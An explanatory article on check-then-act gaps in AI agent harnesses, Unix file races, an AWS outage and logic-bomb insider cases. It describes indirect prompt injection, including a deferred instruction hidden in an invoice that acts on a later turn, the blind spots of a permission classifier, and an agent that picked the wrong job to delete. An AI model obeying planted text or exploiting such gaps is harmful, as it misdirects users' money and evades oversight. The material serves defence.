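# Deferred Triggers and the Gap Between Checking and Acting in AI Agents' Tool Calls

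## How an agent's tool call is checked and carried out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools. The model produces only text. Some of that text can be tool calls, which are structured requests to do things such as send an email or write a file. Ordinary software called the harness carries out these requests, passes the results back to the model and applies any permissions the user or the user's employer has set. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses for *Harness Engineering*, which defines a harness as everything in an agent except the model.

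An agent often acts on something that it or somebody else checked earlier. For example, it reads a price and then buys, or asks for consent and then deletes. In ordinary software, a program can check something that then changes before the program uses it. Security researchers have studied this problem, called time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU), since at least the 1990s. Agents have the same problem and add to it because they take direction from text they read while working. An attacker can write an instruction that stays inactive until a check is over, and a person can approve one action while the agent carries out another.

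Suppose a small company gives an assistant access to its mailbox, its register of suppliers and its bank account. The bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the printing firm's latest invoice. The assistant has to find the email, open the invoice, look the firm up in the register, compare the account number there with the one on the invoice, and ask the bank to transfer the money.

### One pass through the loop

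The harness first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's message. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, in decreasing order of priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

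The model responds to this prompt with either a final answer or a tool call. For the invoice, it would first call a tool to search the mailbox. The call names the tool, gives the search terms as arguments and includes an identifier so that the harness can match the result to the request. The harness runs the search, appends both request and result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The prompt now contains the email, and the model's next calls request the attachment, the supplier's record and the payment, in that order. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

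Throughout this process, the model has only a copy of the record, made when the lookup ran. It has no live connection to the register, so the copy stays the same even if the original changes.

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building on the loop inside the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes the same cycle in five steps. According to the documentation, when the harness denies a tool call, the model receives the rejection as if it were a tool result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The task therefore continues after a call is blocked.

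The two companies use "turn" differently. Anthropic uses it to mean a single pass through the loop, while Bolin uses it to mean everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply, which could include hundreds of tool calls. Bolin's sense is the relevant one for attacks that wait until the user writes again.

### Where the checks sit

A harness can inspect the content before the model reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans file contents, web pages and other tool outputs before they enter the prompt. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning but still passes the content along. Hermes, one of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, is stricter with the project files it loads as background. It scans each file for suspicious patterns and blocks the whole file if it finds a match.

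The model then applies its own judgement, such as by comparing the account number on the invoice with the one in the register, or by deciding to stop and ask. Developers can encourage these checks by writing guidance into the prompt. However, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) holds that such guidance is only more text for the model to read, and that a check that must always happen needs a control outside the model's discretion. An instruction to "always compare account numbers" makes the comparison likely, but it doesn't make the payment tool refuse when the model skips it.

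Permission rules are a control of that outside kind. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, build a whole harness around the distinction, with the model proposing actions and the host application authorizing them. In Claude Code the rules run in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents:

1. Hooks, which are pieces of the developer's own code, can deny the call or pass it on.
2. Deny rules block whatever they match, even if a hook has said yes.
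3. Ask rules send matching calls out for confirmation.
4. The session's permission mode may approve broad classes of action, such as file edits.
5. Allow rules approve specific tools or commands.
6. Anything still undecided goes to a function in the developer's application, which commonly puts the question to a person.

The harness checks the allow list just before the step that would prompt the bookkeeper, so if the company had put its payment tool on that list, with no ask rule to override the entry, she would never see a prompt. Rules also match the form of a call more reliably than its effect. A rule against writing to a folder blocks writes by Claude's file tools and by shell commands that the harness recognizes, but a script that Claude runs can still open files in that folder and write to them directly.

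A confirmation gate stops the agent until a person, or a policy standing in for one, approves the action. Increasingly, the stand-in is another model. In Codex, a reviewer model assesses the exact planned command when the rules would otherwise send it to the user. Barbaste and colleagues report that a timeout or malformed verdict from the reviewer counts as a refusal. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans have started in this mode since August 2026.

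Anthropic's classifier reviews the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or any tool results. Anthropic withholds these so that neither the agent nor a hostile document can persuade the classifier to approve a call. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a particular item, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In the invoice case, the classifier would have the account number in the payment request but neither the invoice nor the register entry that the number came from.

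Last, the tool applies its own access control. The bank verifies the credentials sent with the request and perhaps checks a spending limit. Harnesses often depend on this layer more than users may realize. The Codex sandbox, which restricts what a command can access, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Bolin notes that tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside services to agents, must enforce their own guardrails.

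Few agents have all of these checks. The eleven that Barbaste and colleagues studied range from Codex, which has layered checks, to Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about a hundred lines that by default only limits steps, cost and time. Pi, another of the eleven, runs its built-in tools unconditionally with the user's own permissions. Its developers explain in the documentation that people could mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary. Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding agents, which researchers have documented far better than assistants that pay bills. The same kinds of check presumably apply to those assistants, but it is unclear how often companies install them.

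Even a harness with the right checks can run them too late. Claude Code prompts the user to say whether they trust a project when it starts in a new folder. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) discusses a flaw in versions before 1.0.111 that could let code from an untrusted project execute before the user had answered.

### Why time passes between a check and an action

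The model itself causes some of the delay. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, timed an agent running on GPT-4o in a simulated Slack workspace and found an average gap of 1.70 seconds between two calls when the second relied on the first. When they merged the two calls into a single operation, the gap fell to 0.07 seconds, so the model had spent nearly all of that time interpreting the first result before requesting the next step. Agents that reason at length before each call probably leave longer gaps. The 1.70-second average is also for neighbouring calls, and an assistant processing invoices might read the supplier register at the start and send the payments dozens of calls later.

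Waiting for a person takes longer. In Anthropic's SDK, an approval request can stay pending indefinitely, and a developer who expects a long wait can let the program exit and resume the session later. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar process for its own toolkit, in which the run records an interruption instead of taking the action, the application stores the run's state, and the same run continues when the decision arrives. If the assistant asks on Friday and the bookkeeper approves on Monday, the payment goes ahead based on what the agent read on Friday, unless somebody has built in a fresh lookup.

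The interval can grow longer still when it spans separate sessions. When a user resumes an old session, Anthropic's SDK restores the earlier context, including the contents of files the agent had read. Some harnesses also carry material into new sessions. A background process in Codex extracts memories from recent work and inserts them into later prompts, while Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, puts what it extracts into an inbox for the user to review first. Permissions can also persist. Barbaste and colleagues note that the harness Mistral Vibe now keeps a user's "always allow" decisions across sessions.

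In a long session, earlier instructions can also be lost. Once the prompt nears the model's size limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. If the bookkeeper wrote at nine o'clock that the assistant should ask her about anything over 2,000 euros, that instruction may no longer be in the prompt by the afternoon. A permission rule with the same limit would still apply.

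### Other people's instructions, the user's authority

Everything described so far could go wrong by accident, but attackers can also exploit how a model takes in text. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, in the hope that the agent follows them as if they came from the user. It is called "indirect" to distinguish it from a user typing a manipulative prompt. The attacker needs no account or contact with the agent, only a way to get text in front of it, such as emailing an invoice.

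The weakness is hard to remove because, as Rashidi puts it, a language model processes a user's instruction, a web page and a tool's output as the same kind of token. The roles in the prompt indicate which text deserves more weight, but they don't isolate text the way memory protection keeps one program out of another's memory.

What happens next fits an older security term, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone leads into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory.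 The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters". It drew authority both from the user who ran it and from its own permission, and it had no way to express which of the two it meant to use for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking for the billing file by name would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files.

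An agent that pays invoices is in a similar position. It has authority through the company's bank credentials, and it takes directions from the bookkeeper and, if an injection succeeds, from whoever wrote the email. The bank's access control cannot distinguish between the two because the request arrives with valid credentials in both cases. The agent's position is arguably worse because the author of an email can supply anything expressible in words, while the Tymshare user could supply only a file name.

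### Three ways the payment goes wrong

*The payee record changes after the check.* The assistant looks up the printing firm at ten, finds that the account number matches the invoice, and asks for confirmation. At half past ten somebody edits the payee record. At eleven the bookkeeper says yes. The payment tool takes a supplier's name and fetches the account number itself, so it sends the money to the new account. Nobody has tampered with the model or hidden an instruction anywhere. Lilienthal and Hong count such a case as a TOCTOU flaw whether an adversary or an unrelated process made the change. Having the assistant copy the account number into the payment request would avoid this loss, but if the printing firm really had moved banks at half past ten, the money would go to the old account.

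*A planted instruction can take effect in a later turn.* Hidden text in the invoice tells the assistant to do something when the user next writes. The assistant reports on the invoice normally, so a check for odd behaviour at that moment finds none. When the bookkeeper later sends an ordinary request about something else, the assistant acts on the attacker's instruction in that turn. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, a security researcher's account of tests on Google's assistant, describes a protection with this gap. It blocked access to private documents during the turn in which the assistant read untrusted content, but no longer applied in the next turn.

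*The approval covers something other than the payment sent.* The bookkeeper sees a prompt that reads "Pay the printing firm?" and agrees, but the request sent to the bank has a different amount, or an account that the prompt never displayed. This can happen without an attacker. In an example from Anthropic's own incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the closest match by name from a shared cluster and tried to delete it. An assistant could choose between two printing firms in the same way. The approval may also be too broad from the start. Anthropic's SDK lets an application offer to remember an approval so that matching calls skip the prompt, and next month's invoice may be a matching call.

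The three payments look alike to the bank because each is a valid request from the company's own account, but they need different remedies. For the altered record, the company needs a way to detect or prevent the change. That would not help with the hidden text, because a stranger's words can still influence the agent after the screening even when the register is correct. In the case of the mismatched approval, the register and the conversation may both be free of tampering, but nothing ensures that the details the bank receives match those the bookkeeper approved.

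Rashidi's survey of 39 papers on the security of coding agents suggests that the research divides along similar lines. It traces the work to four underlying defects, three of which apply to the invoice: models do not separate content from instructions, systems check an authorization once and rely on it from then on, and controls check whether an action is permitted but not whether anyone currently intends it. None of the survey's seventeen categories of work addresses more than two of the four defects. The defects fit the invoice loosely in one respect, because Rashidi groups stale data and lingering permissions together, although rechecking the supplier register would not narrow an overly broad "always allow" permission.

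## Check-then-act races in operating systems

The altered payee record has a close counterpart in Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux. A Unix administrator can mark a program as "setuid", so that it runs with the privileges of its owner instead of those of the person who starts it. If the owner is root, the account with unrestricted rights, the program can open any file on the machine. Like Tymshare's compiler, it can then overwrite a protected file for a user who has no right to change it.

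Unix has had a call for this problem, access(), since 1979. A program calls it before opening a file, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) reports whether the person who started the program may read or write the file with that name. If so, the program passes the same name to open(). A check like this would presumably have protected Tymshare's billing records, as long as nothing changed between the two calls.

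### The same name, a different file

The kernel carries out each call as one indivisible step, but other programs can run between two calls. The kernel also looks up a file name again on every call, so anyone who can change a folder in the path can make the name lead to a different file after access() returns.

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) gives the example of xterm, a program that displays a terminal window and can log the session to a file the user chooses. Suppose the user picks a file in a shared temporary folder, and access() confirms that she may write to it. If she replaces the file with a link to the system's password file before open() runs, open() will open the password file, because xterm has root's rights. Several versions of xterm had this flaw. The same kind of race can follow a check of a file's type. A mail program called binmail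 confirmed that the recipient's mailbox was an ordinary file and not a link, then added the letter to whatever had that name a moment later.

The general problem is older than access(). Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, quote a description that McPhee published in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1974. (Much of this literature spells the abbreviation with a third T.)

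Bishop and Dilger give two conditions for an exploitable flaw. What they call the programming condition holds when a program makes two calls and the second relies on what the first established, which leaves a window between them. The environmental condition holds when an untrusted user can undo what the first call established during that window. A program that checks and then opens a file in a folder that only root can change meets the programming condition but is safe, because no untrusted user can swap the file.

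The environmental condition is easier to meet than it may look. A name such as /projects/reports/june passes through two folders, and anyone who can alter either one can make the name point to a different file. The program therefore has to check who owns each part of the path and who can write to it. If the program will read the file, the contents matter too, because someone could edit them without changing the name.

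A program meets the programming condition when it makes two calls that each look up the file by name, which leaves an opening for someone to swap the file between the calls. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that stays attached to that file even if somebody later renames or replaces it. There is no opening for a swap if both calls use a descriptor, or if the first call turns the name into a descriptor and the second uses that descriptor.

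Bishop and Dilger wrote a tool that scans source code for such pairs of calls and ran it on sendmail, a mail server. It flagged 24 pairs, and they kept five after checking them by hand. One of the five would have let an attacker read other users' confidential files or mail. They also showed that whether a program contains such a flaw is undecidable in general, so no tool can give the right answer for every program. Tsafrir and colleagues counted 450 reports of link-swapping vulnerabilities in the US National Vulnerability Database by September 2007. *Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) reported more than 600.

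### Repeating the check

Programmers had long believed that no sequence of ordinary system calls could make access() safe. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved this under three assumptions: the program can learn the user's rights only through the file's name, no call both checks those rights and returns a fixed reference to the file, and the attacker can always make a change between one call and the next.

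The proof treats any attempted solution as a sequence of calls, some of which check access. An attacker who wins every race makes the file name refer to a permitted file just before each check and to a forbidden file just after it. Every check then examines the permitted file, and all the remaining calls find the same forbidden one, so the program finds no inconsistency however often it compares its results.

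Dean and Hu ruled out a portable, deterministic fix that uses only access() and open(). They set aside kernel changes and also the option of having programs give up their privileges, which they considered slow and hard to make portable. They point out that the argument extends to any system that cannot check an object and acquire it in a single step. An example would be a payment tool that looks up a supplier by name some time after the agent did.

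They then relaxed the third assumption. A real attacker wins each race only some of the time, so a program could require the attacker to win many in a row. Their defence calls access() and open() as usual, then repeats the pair *k* more times, checking after each repeat that it has opened the same file as before. An attacker has to switch the file between every two neighbouring calls, which makes 2*k* + 1 races. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with a probability of about *p*²ᵏ⁺¹.

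Dean and Hu suggest *k* = 7, which makes fifteen races. They had observed values of *p*, the chance of winning a single race, between roughly one in a million and one in ten. Even at one in ten, the chance of winning all fifteen is 10⁻¹⁵, and a million attempts took them tens of hours. The program's work grows only in proportion to *k*.

The measurements behind *p* varied enormously with the hardware. Against the plain access() and open() sequence, the attack succeeded 14 times in a million on a single-processor machine running FreeBSD, and 117,573 times in a million on a Sun workstation with two processors. With a single extra round it never succeeded on either. To have anything to measure, Dean and Hu inserted short pauses of partly random length into the program, which made the races easy to win. On Linux they got these results:

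| Extra rounds (*k*) | Races to win | Successful attacks in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99,992 |
| 1 | 3 | 43,479 |
| 2 | 5 | 16,479 |
| 3 | 7 | 5,931 |
| 4 | 9 | 1,773 |
| 5 | 11 | 550 |

Each round cut the success rate by more than half, the multiplying effect that the formula predicts. But in the same series of experiments, a well-tuned attacker succeeded almost every time when the pauses had a fixed length, even at moderately large values of *k*. Dean and Hu recognized that an attacker who could synchronize with the program was the greatest threat to the scheme, and they relied on random delays to prevent this.

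A year later, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005), a reply with the same main title, showed that the delays were not enough, because an attacker could influence how long the program's file operations took and tell how far the program had got. With *k* = 7, the attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. If all fifteen races were equally hard, even the FreeBSD result means the attacker won each one more than 99% of the time. Raising *k* did little good. Borisov and colleagues also tried a version of the defence that made its calls in an unpredictable order, and at *k* = 100 they still won between 19% and 88% of trials, depending on the system.

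In a note quoted by Tsafrir and colleagues, Hu conceded that the reply had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme. He added that the theory still held, but only if the attacker had a real chance of losing the race. Tsafrir and colleagues then proposed a similar but stronger defence. Porter and colleagues report that by 2009 other researchers had defeated both probabilistic defences and a class of detectors built into the kernel.

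Even without the attack, the repeated-check defence would have been limited to uses that are harmless when done eight times, because it repeats the use as well as the check. Opening a file to read it is usually harmless, but opening some devices has side effects, such as rewinding a tape, and repeating a payment would send the money eight times. Whether an agent gains from repeating only the check depends largely on how much control the attacker has over the timing.

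### Remedies that do not depend on speed

A file name can come to refer to a different file, so the surest protection is to open the file once and do everything afterwards through its descriptor. To fix the flaw that Bishop and Dilger reported, sendmail's developers made version 8.7 change a file's permissions through its descriptor instead of looking up the name again. This approach works only if every later operation accepts a descriptor and the descriptor provides the information that the program wants to check. A descriptor doesn't provide all the information that access() checks. Tsafrir and colleagues describe a file that anyone may read, inside a folder that only its owner may enter. Other users can't reach the file, but a root program that inspects the descriptor would learn only that the file itself is readable. Using a descriptor also doesn't stop somebody from editing the file's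 contents.

Programmers are still moving software over to this approach. In 2025, version 1.24 of the Go programming language added an interface called os.Root, because the usual method of resolving the links in a name and then checking the result was open to these races. On most systems os.Root holds a descriptor for a folder, and according to Go's source documentation, it continues to refer to that folder if somebody moves it. os.Root is still vulnerable when a program runs on top of Node.js, which lacks the underlying calls for opening a file relative to a folder descriptor, according to the Go Blog.

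Another remedy is to make the check and the use atomic, meaning that they happen as one step and nothing can change between them. Dean and Hu suggested a new option for open() that would make the kernel check the request against the user's rights instead of the program's. Linux has since added a call named openat2(), which takes restrictions along with the file name. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, a program can forbid links anywhere in the path or confine the lookup to a given folder, and the kernel enforces this during the lookup. The program gets either the file or an error, so it doesn't have to rely on the result of a separate check.

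Only the people who maintain the operating system can add such a call, and each call covers only the conditions they thought to include. Porter and colleagues counted more than a dozen system calls that Linux and Solaris developers had added over seven years to deal with file races. They thought this was a poor long-term strategy, partly because a more complicated interface creates its own security risks. A program that uses a new call also depends on the system having it. According to the Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, the GNU C library, through which most Linux programs reach the kernel, provides no ready-made function for openat2().

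A program can also skip the advance check. It temporarily gives up its special privileges, tries to open the file as the ordinary user, and accepts failure if the kernel refuses. The kernel checks permissions as it opens the file, so the program doesn't rely on an earlier check that could be out of date. This also addresses Hardy's complaint about the compiler that held authority from two sources, since the program now uses only the user's authority.

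Giving up privileges reliably is difficult. Dean and Hu call the system calls for doing so a "rats nest", because calls with the same name behave differently on different versions of Unix and can fail silently. A cleaner variant starts a second process that permanently drops its privileges, opens the file and passes the descriptor back. Borisov and colleagues timed this on Linux at 135 microseconds, compared with 3 for the unsafe sequence and 30 for Dean and Hu's defence at *k* = 7. They described the method as secure and portable, but Tsafrir and colleagues disputed its portability because dropping privileges and passing a descriptor between processes both vary between systems. Nobody in this exchange disputed that the method is secure where it works, and a delay of about a tenth of a millisecond seems acceptable for most programs.

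The 2024 edition of POSIX, the specification that Unix-like systems follow, still includes access(). The Linux manual page hosted by CS50, Harvard's introductory computing course, warns that using access() to check a user's rights before opening a file creates a security hole, and advises programmers to avoid it.

### Why locks and transactions did not settle the matter

Locking the file during the check and unlocking it after the use does not reliably prevent the race. Unix file locks are advisory by default, so they restrain only programs that check for them, and an attacker's program can ignore them. Linux for a time offered mandatory locks that the kernel enforced, but these had their own race, in which one process could alter the data just after another had obtained the lock. Layton recorded in 2021, in the Linux manual page *fcntl.2*, that Linux 5.15 and later versions do not support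 mandatory locks. Even a dependable lock on a file would not stop an attacker from pointing its name at another file.

Some tools coordinate through a separate lock file, which also works only if every program checks it. Linux keeps its user accounts in three files that have to agree, and the standard tools for editing them create lock files to avoid interfering with each other. Porter and colleagues observe that a careless administrator can still corrupt the accounts by opening one of the files in an ordinary editor.

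Transactions are a more general solution. Databases have long let a program group several operations so that they take effect together or not at all, without interference from other work. Porter and colleagues built TxOS, a version of Linux that supports transactions for operating system calls. The programmer marks the beginning and end of a block that contains, say, access() and open(), and the kernel ensures that any outside change to the same files happens before or after the whole block. If two transactions conflict, the kernel cancels one and runs it again. An attacker can still swap the file, but both calls will use the same file.

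TxOS slowed programs only modestly. Installing a software package as a single transaction took 10% longer, and compiling Linux without transactions ran at nearly normal speed on the modified system. Building TxOS was a much larger burden, because the researchers had to redesign several central parts of the kernel. TxOS also works on only one machine, and a transaction cannot send a message to a program outside it and wait for the reply. The kernel may hold the message until the transaction finishes, but the transaction cannot finish until the reply arrives. An agent would have this problem whenever it consulted a remote model between its check and its action.

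The OSCAR Lab project page describes TxOS as a proof of concept, built on a 2007 version of Linux, that supports transactions for 150 system calls. Microsoft went further and shipped file transactions with Windows Vista. Its *Alternatives to using Transactional NTFS* reports "extremely limited developer interest", which it attributes mainly to the feature's complexity. It recommends simpler methods, such as writing a new version of a document to a separate file and then replacing the old file in one operation. Microsoft repeats this advice in the feature's documentation and says that future versions of Windows may not include the feature. Most of the suggested substitutes protect data from a half-finished update, which is a different need from stopping an attacker who swaps a file between two calls.

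### An outage with no attacker

A stale check can do great damage even when nobody is trying to exploit it. On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost access to its DynamoDB database service in the Northern Virginia region. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (AWS, 2025) attributes the failure to a race between two copies of AWS's own software.

The software kept DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS) up to date. DNS translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of the machines behind it, so here too the same name could later lead somewhere else. One component, the Planner, regularly produced plans listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another component, the Enactor, applied the plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in place, then worked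 through a long list of addresses to update.

That night one Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its own, much older one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but the result was now out of date. By then the faster Enactor had started a clean-up routine that deletes plans far older than the one just applied. The routine deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every numerical address for the regional service.

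The deletion left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct it by hand. They restored the DNS information at 2:25 AM, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began. Other services that depended on DynamoDB took longer to recover, and AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 PM.

Both of Bishop and Dilger's conditions were present, with another Enactor in the attacker's place. The delay that opened the window was accidental, but it had much the same effect as the slowdowns that Borisov and colleagues caused on purpose. Each AWS Enactor replaced the plan for an address in a single transaction, so two Enactors could not leave a mixture of old and new. But the Enactor compared plan ages only once, at the start and outside those transactions. If each transaction had included the comparison, the slow Enactor's update would presumably have failed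 when it reached the regional address.

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide after the outage. It said that before turning them back on it would fix the race and add protections against applying an incorrect plan.

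## Logic bombs and how they were found

A logic bomb is code hidden in a system to do harm when a set condition is met. The attacker can finish the work months or years ahead, because the harmful code is already present during any check and stays inactive until its trigger. In a file race, by contrast, the attacker has to change something in the moments after a check.

To plant a logic bomb, somebody needs access to the system, usually through a job. The code stays inactive until a trigger, such as a date or the removal of an account, and then, in most known cases, deletes data or locks people out. The inactive period makes a logic bomb hard to catch by testing, because a test run in October won't show what the code will do in January. But anyone who opens the file can find the code, even before it is triggered. A deferred instruction in an email waits for its trigger in much the same way,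 although it is text that a model may or may not follow, and its author needs no account on the system.

Trial software that stops working after a month also has a trigger and an effect, but people don't normally call it a logic bomb, because the seller tells customers about the limit. The boundary was disputed in lawsuits in 1996 and 1998 against two companies that built time limits into their software. Both were sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

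### Eight cases

In seven of these eight cases, the person who planted the code (or who allegedly did, in Yu's case) was an employee or contractor.

| Where and when | Who planted it | Trigger | Delay | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, 1996 | Tony Xiaotong Yu, programmer and trader (alleged) | 20 July 2000 | About four years | Other programmers found it first | Indictment in 2000 |
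| UBS PaineWebber, 2002 | Roger Duronio, systems administrator | 4 March 2002 | Ran ten days after he resigned | It ran | 97 months in prison |
| Medco, 2003 | Yung-Hsun Lin, systems administrator | His birthday in 2004, then in 2005 | Over six months, then another year | A colleague was investigating a system error | 30 months |
| Fannie Mae, 2008 | Rajendrasinh Makwana, contract engineer | 31 January 2009 | 99 days | A colleague scrolled to the end of a script | 41 months |
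| South Korean banks and media companies, 2013 | Outside attackers | Probably a set time | Unclear | It ran | Wiped drives at five or more organizations |
| Siemens, 2014–2016 | David Tinley, contract employee | Expiry dates | Recurred over about two years | He gave staff a password while he was away | Six months |
| US Army Reserve, 2014 | Mittesh Das, contractor | Took effect the day after a contract changed hands | Days | Troubleshooting after it ran | 24 months |
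| Company in Beachwood, Ohio, 2019 | Davis Lu, software developer | The disabling of his own account | At least five weeks | It ran | Four years |

Colleagues found three of the bombs before they did any damage, and all three had been set at least three months ahead. The bombs at UBS PaineWebber, the Army Reserve and the Ohio company had shorter delays, as far as the dates are known, and all of them ran. A long delay gives other people more time to find the code, but eight cases are too few to establish a pattern.

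The people who planted logic bombs had various reasons to accept that risk. Duronio wanted money as well as revenge. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2006), he was angry that his bonus was $32,500 instead of the $50,000 he had expected, and on the day he resigned he went straight to his broker's office to bet against the company's shares. His options expired on 15 March, according to the department's announcement of the charges, *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2002), so the code had to run before then. On 4 March it began deleting files on more than 1,000 computers. UBS PaineWebber spent over $3 million assessing and repairing the damage, but the share price held steady and Duronio lost everything he had bet.

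Tinley's logic bombs made the programs he designed for Siemens malfunction after a certain date, and the company, unaware of the cause, called him back to fix them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). In the South Korean attack, the attackers presumably used the delay to make the victims' machines fail together, before one organization could warn the others.

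### Makwana's last day at Fannie Mae

Makwana was a Unix engineer who had been a contractor at Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, since 2006. Around 10 October 2008 he changed settings on the company's servers without his supervisor's permission, and he was dismissed for it on 24 October. Inman (2009) gives the following times from the FBI's complaint. Makwana learned of his dismissal at about 1 p.m. At 2:53 p.m. somebody using his user ID, from the network address of his work laptop, logged in to a development server that only 10 to 20 people could use. He handed in the laptop at 4:30 p.m. His account kept its full rights until at least 10 p.m., according to CRN's *Fannie Mae Servers Targeted By Logic Bomb*.

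The malicious script was at the bottom of a legitimate one that ran every morning at nine. On 31 January 2009 it would have blocked logins, erased the data on about 4,000 servers and switched them off. According to the complaint, quoted in CIO's *Fannie Mae engineer indicted for planting server bomb*, staff could then have restarted the servers only by going to a data centre. Fannie Mae's engineers believed the damage would have cost millions of dollars and disrupted or halted operations for at least a week.

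By that date Makwana would have had no contract, laptop or account for more than three months, but the morning routine would still have run his code. Fannie Mae's systems checked his authority when he logged in to plant the script, and apparently nothing would have checked it again when the script ran. A planted action can therefore outlast the authority of the person who planted it, since withdrawing Makwana's permissions had no effect on what he had already arranged.

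On 29 October another engineer opened the legitimate script, scrolled past about a page of blank lines to the end, and found the malicious code, "only by chance" according to the complaint. A jury convicted Makwana in October 2010. A judge sentenced him that December (U.S. Department of Justice, *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison*, 2010).

### Who else read the code

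Fannie Mae had dismissed Makwana for changing its servers without permission, so it already knew that one engineer could change them alone. Requiring a second person to approve each change might have stopped both the earlier script and the malicious one.

Cappelli, Caron and colleagues at CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, drew on the centre's database of more than 200 insider cases for *Programming Techniques Used as an Insider Attack Tool* (2008). Insiders had used programming techniques in fifteen of these cases, including logic bombs in six. The researchers judged that in all fifteen, controls on changes to critical software might have revealed the tampering before the code went live. Some of the organizations already had tools that logged each change, but either the tools let people release software without a second person's approval or nobody audited the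 logs.

This judgement is made in hindsight, and a review can miss things. One programmer in the CERT set added two lines to his employer's main product and submitted them from his boss's computer, under his boss's username, so the change would have been logged under the wrong name. A second reader could still have questioned the two lines, but only if they noticed them. The code ran five months after the programmer left voluntarily.

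Cappelli and colleagues also recommend that independent testers run modified software before release. Such testing would probably be less effective than reading the code against a bomb with a date trigger, unless the testers also moved the clock forward. Reviews are also less common once software is in everyday use. Cappelli told Dark Reading that insiders who attack through source code usually do so in the maintenance phase, when the program is stable and "nobody is really watching".

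A single review when the code was first added would not have covered everything Lin did at Medco, which handled prescriptions. He planted his bomb on 2 October 2003 because he feared layoffs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison for Planting "Logic Bomb"* (2008). Its targets included a database that pharmacists used to check whether a patient's drugs conflicted. Lin survived the layoffs a few days later but left the code in. The indictment, summarized in the department's *Systems Administrator Arrested on Indictment Charging Him with Setting Computer "Logic Bomb"* (2006), alleges that he altered it that November. An error in the code kept it from working on his birthday in April 2004. He allegedly corrected the error in September and set the bomb for his next birthday. A review in October 2003 could not have covered these later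 edits, but each one gave Medco another chance to notice the code, if anyone had been checking changes.

Lin's colleague found the bomb on 1 January 2005, more than eight months after the first trigger date and almost four months before the second. If Lin had written the code correctly, it would have wiped more than 70 servers before anyone at Medco knew about it.

At Medco, Fannie Mae and Siemens, the code was discovered because someone other than its author opened the file. At Siemens this took about two years, because Tinley had locked his work with a password. SecurityWeek, citing the legal news service Law360, reported that the programs were spreadsheets for managing orders. Siemens relied on Tinley to repair them, and he had a reason not to reveal why they failed. In May 2016 the spreadsheets failed while he was out of town, so he gave the password to Siemens staff, who found the logic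 bombs.

### Access removed, code left behind

If Fannie Mae had closed Makwana's account before telling him he was dismissed, he could not have used it to plant the script that afternoon. Delays like this were common. Cappelli told PropertyCasualty360 (2005) that some organizations failed to disable a dismissed employee's access at all, while others missed one gap that the person then found. She was commenting on a study of 49 incidents of insider sabotage, in which most of the attackers were former employees. Removing access promptly would help against many of them.

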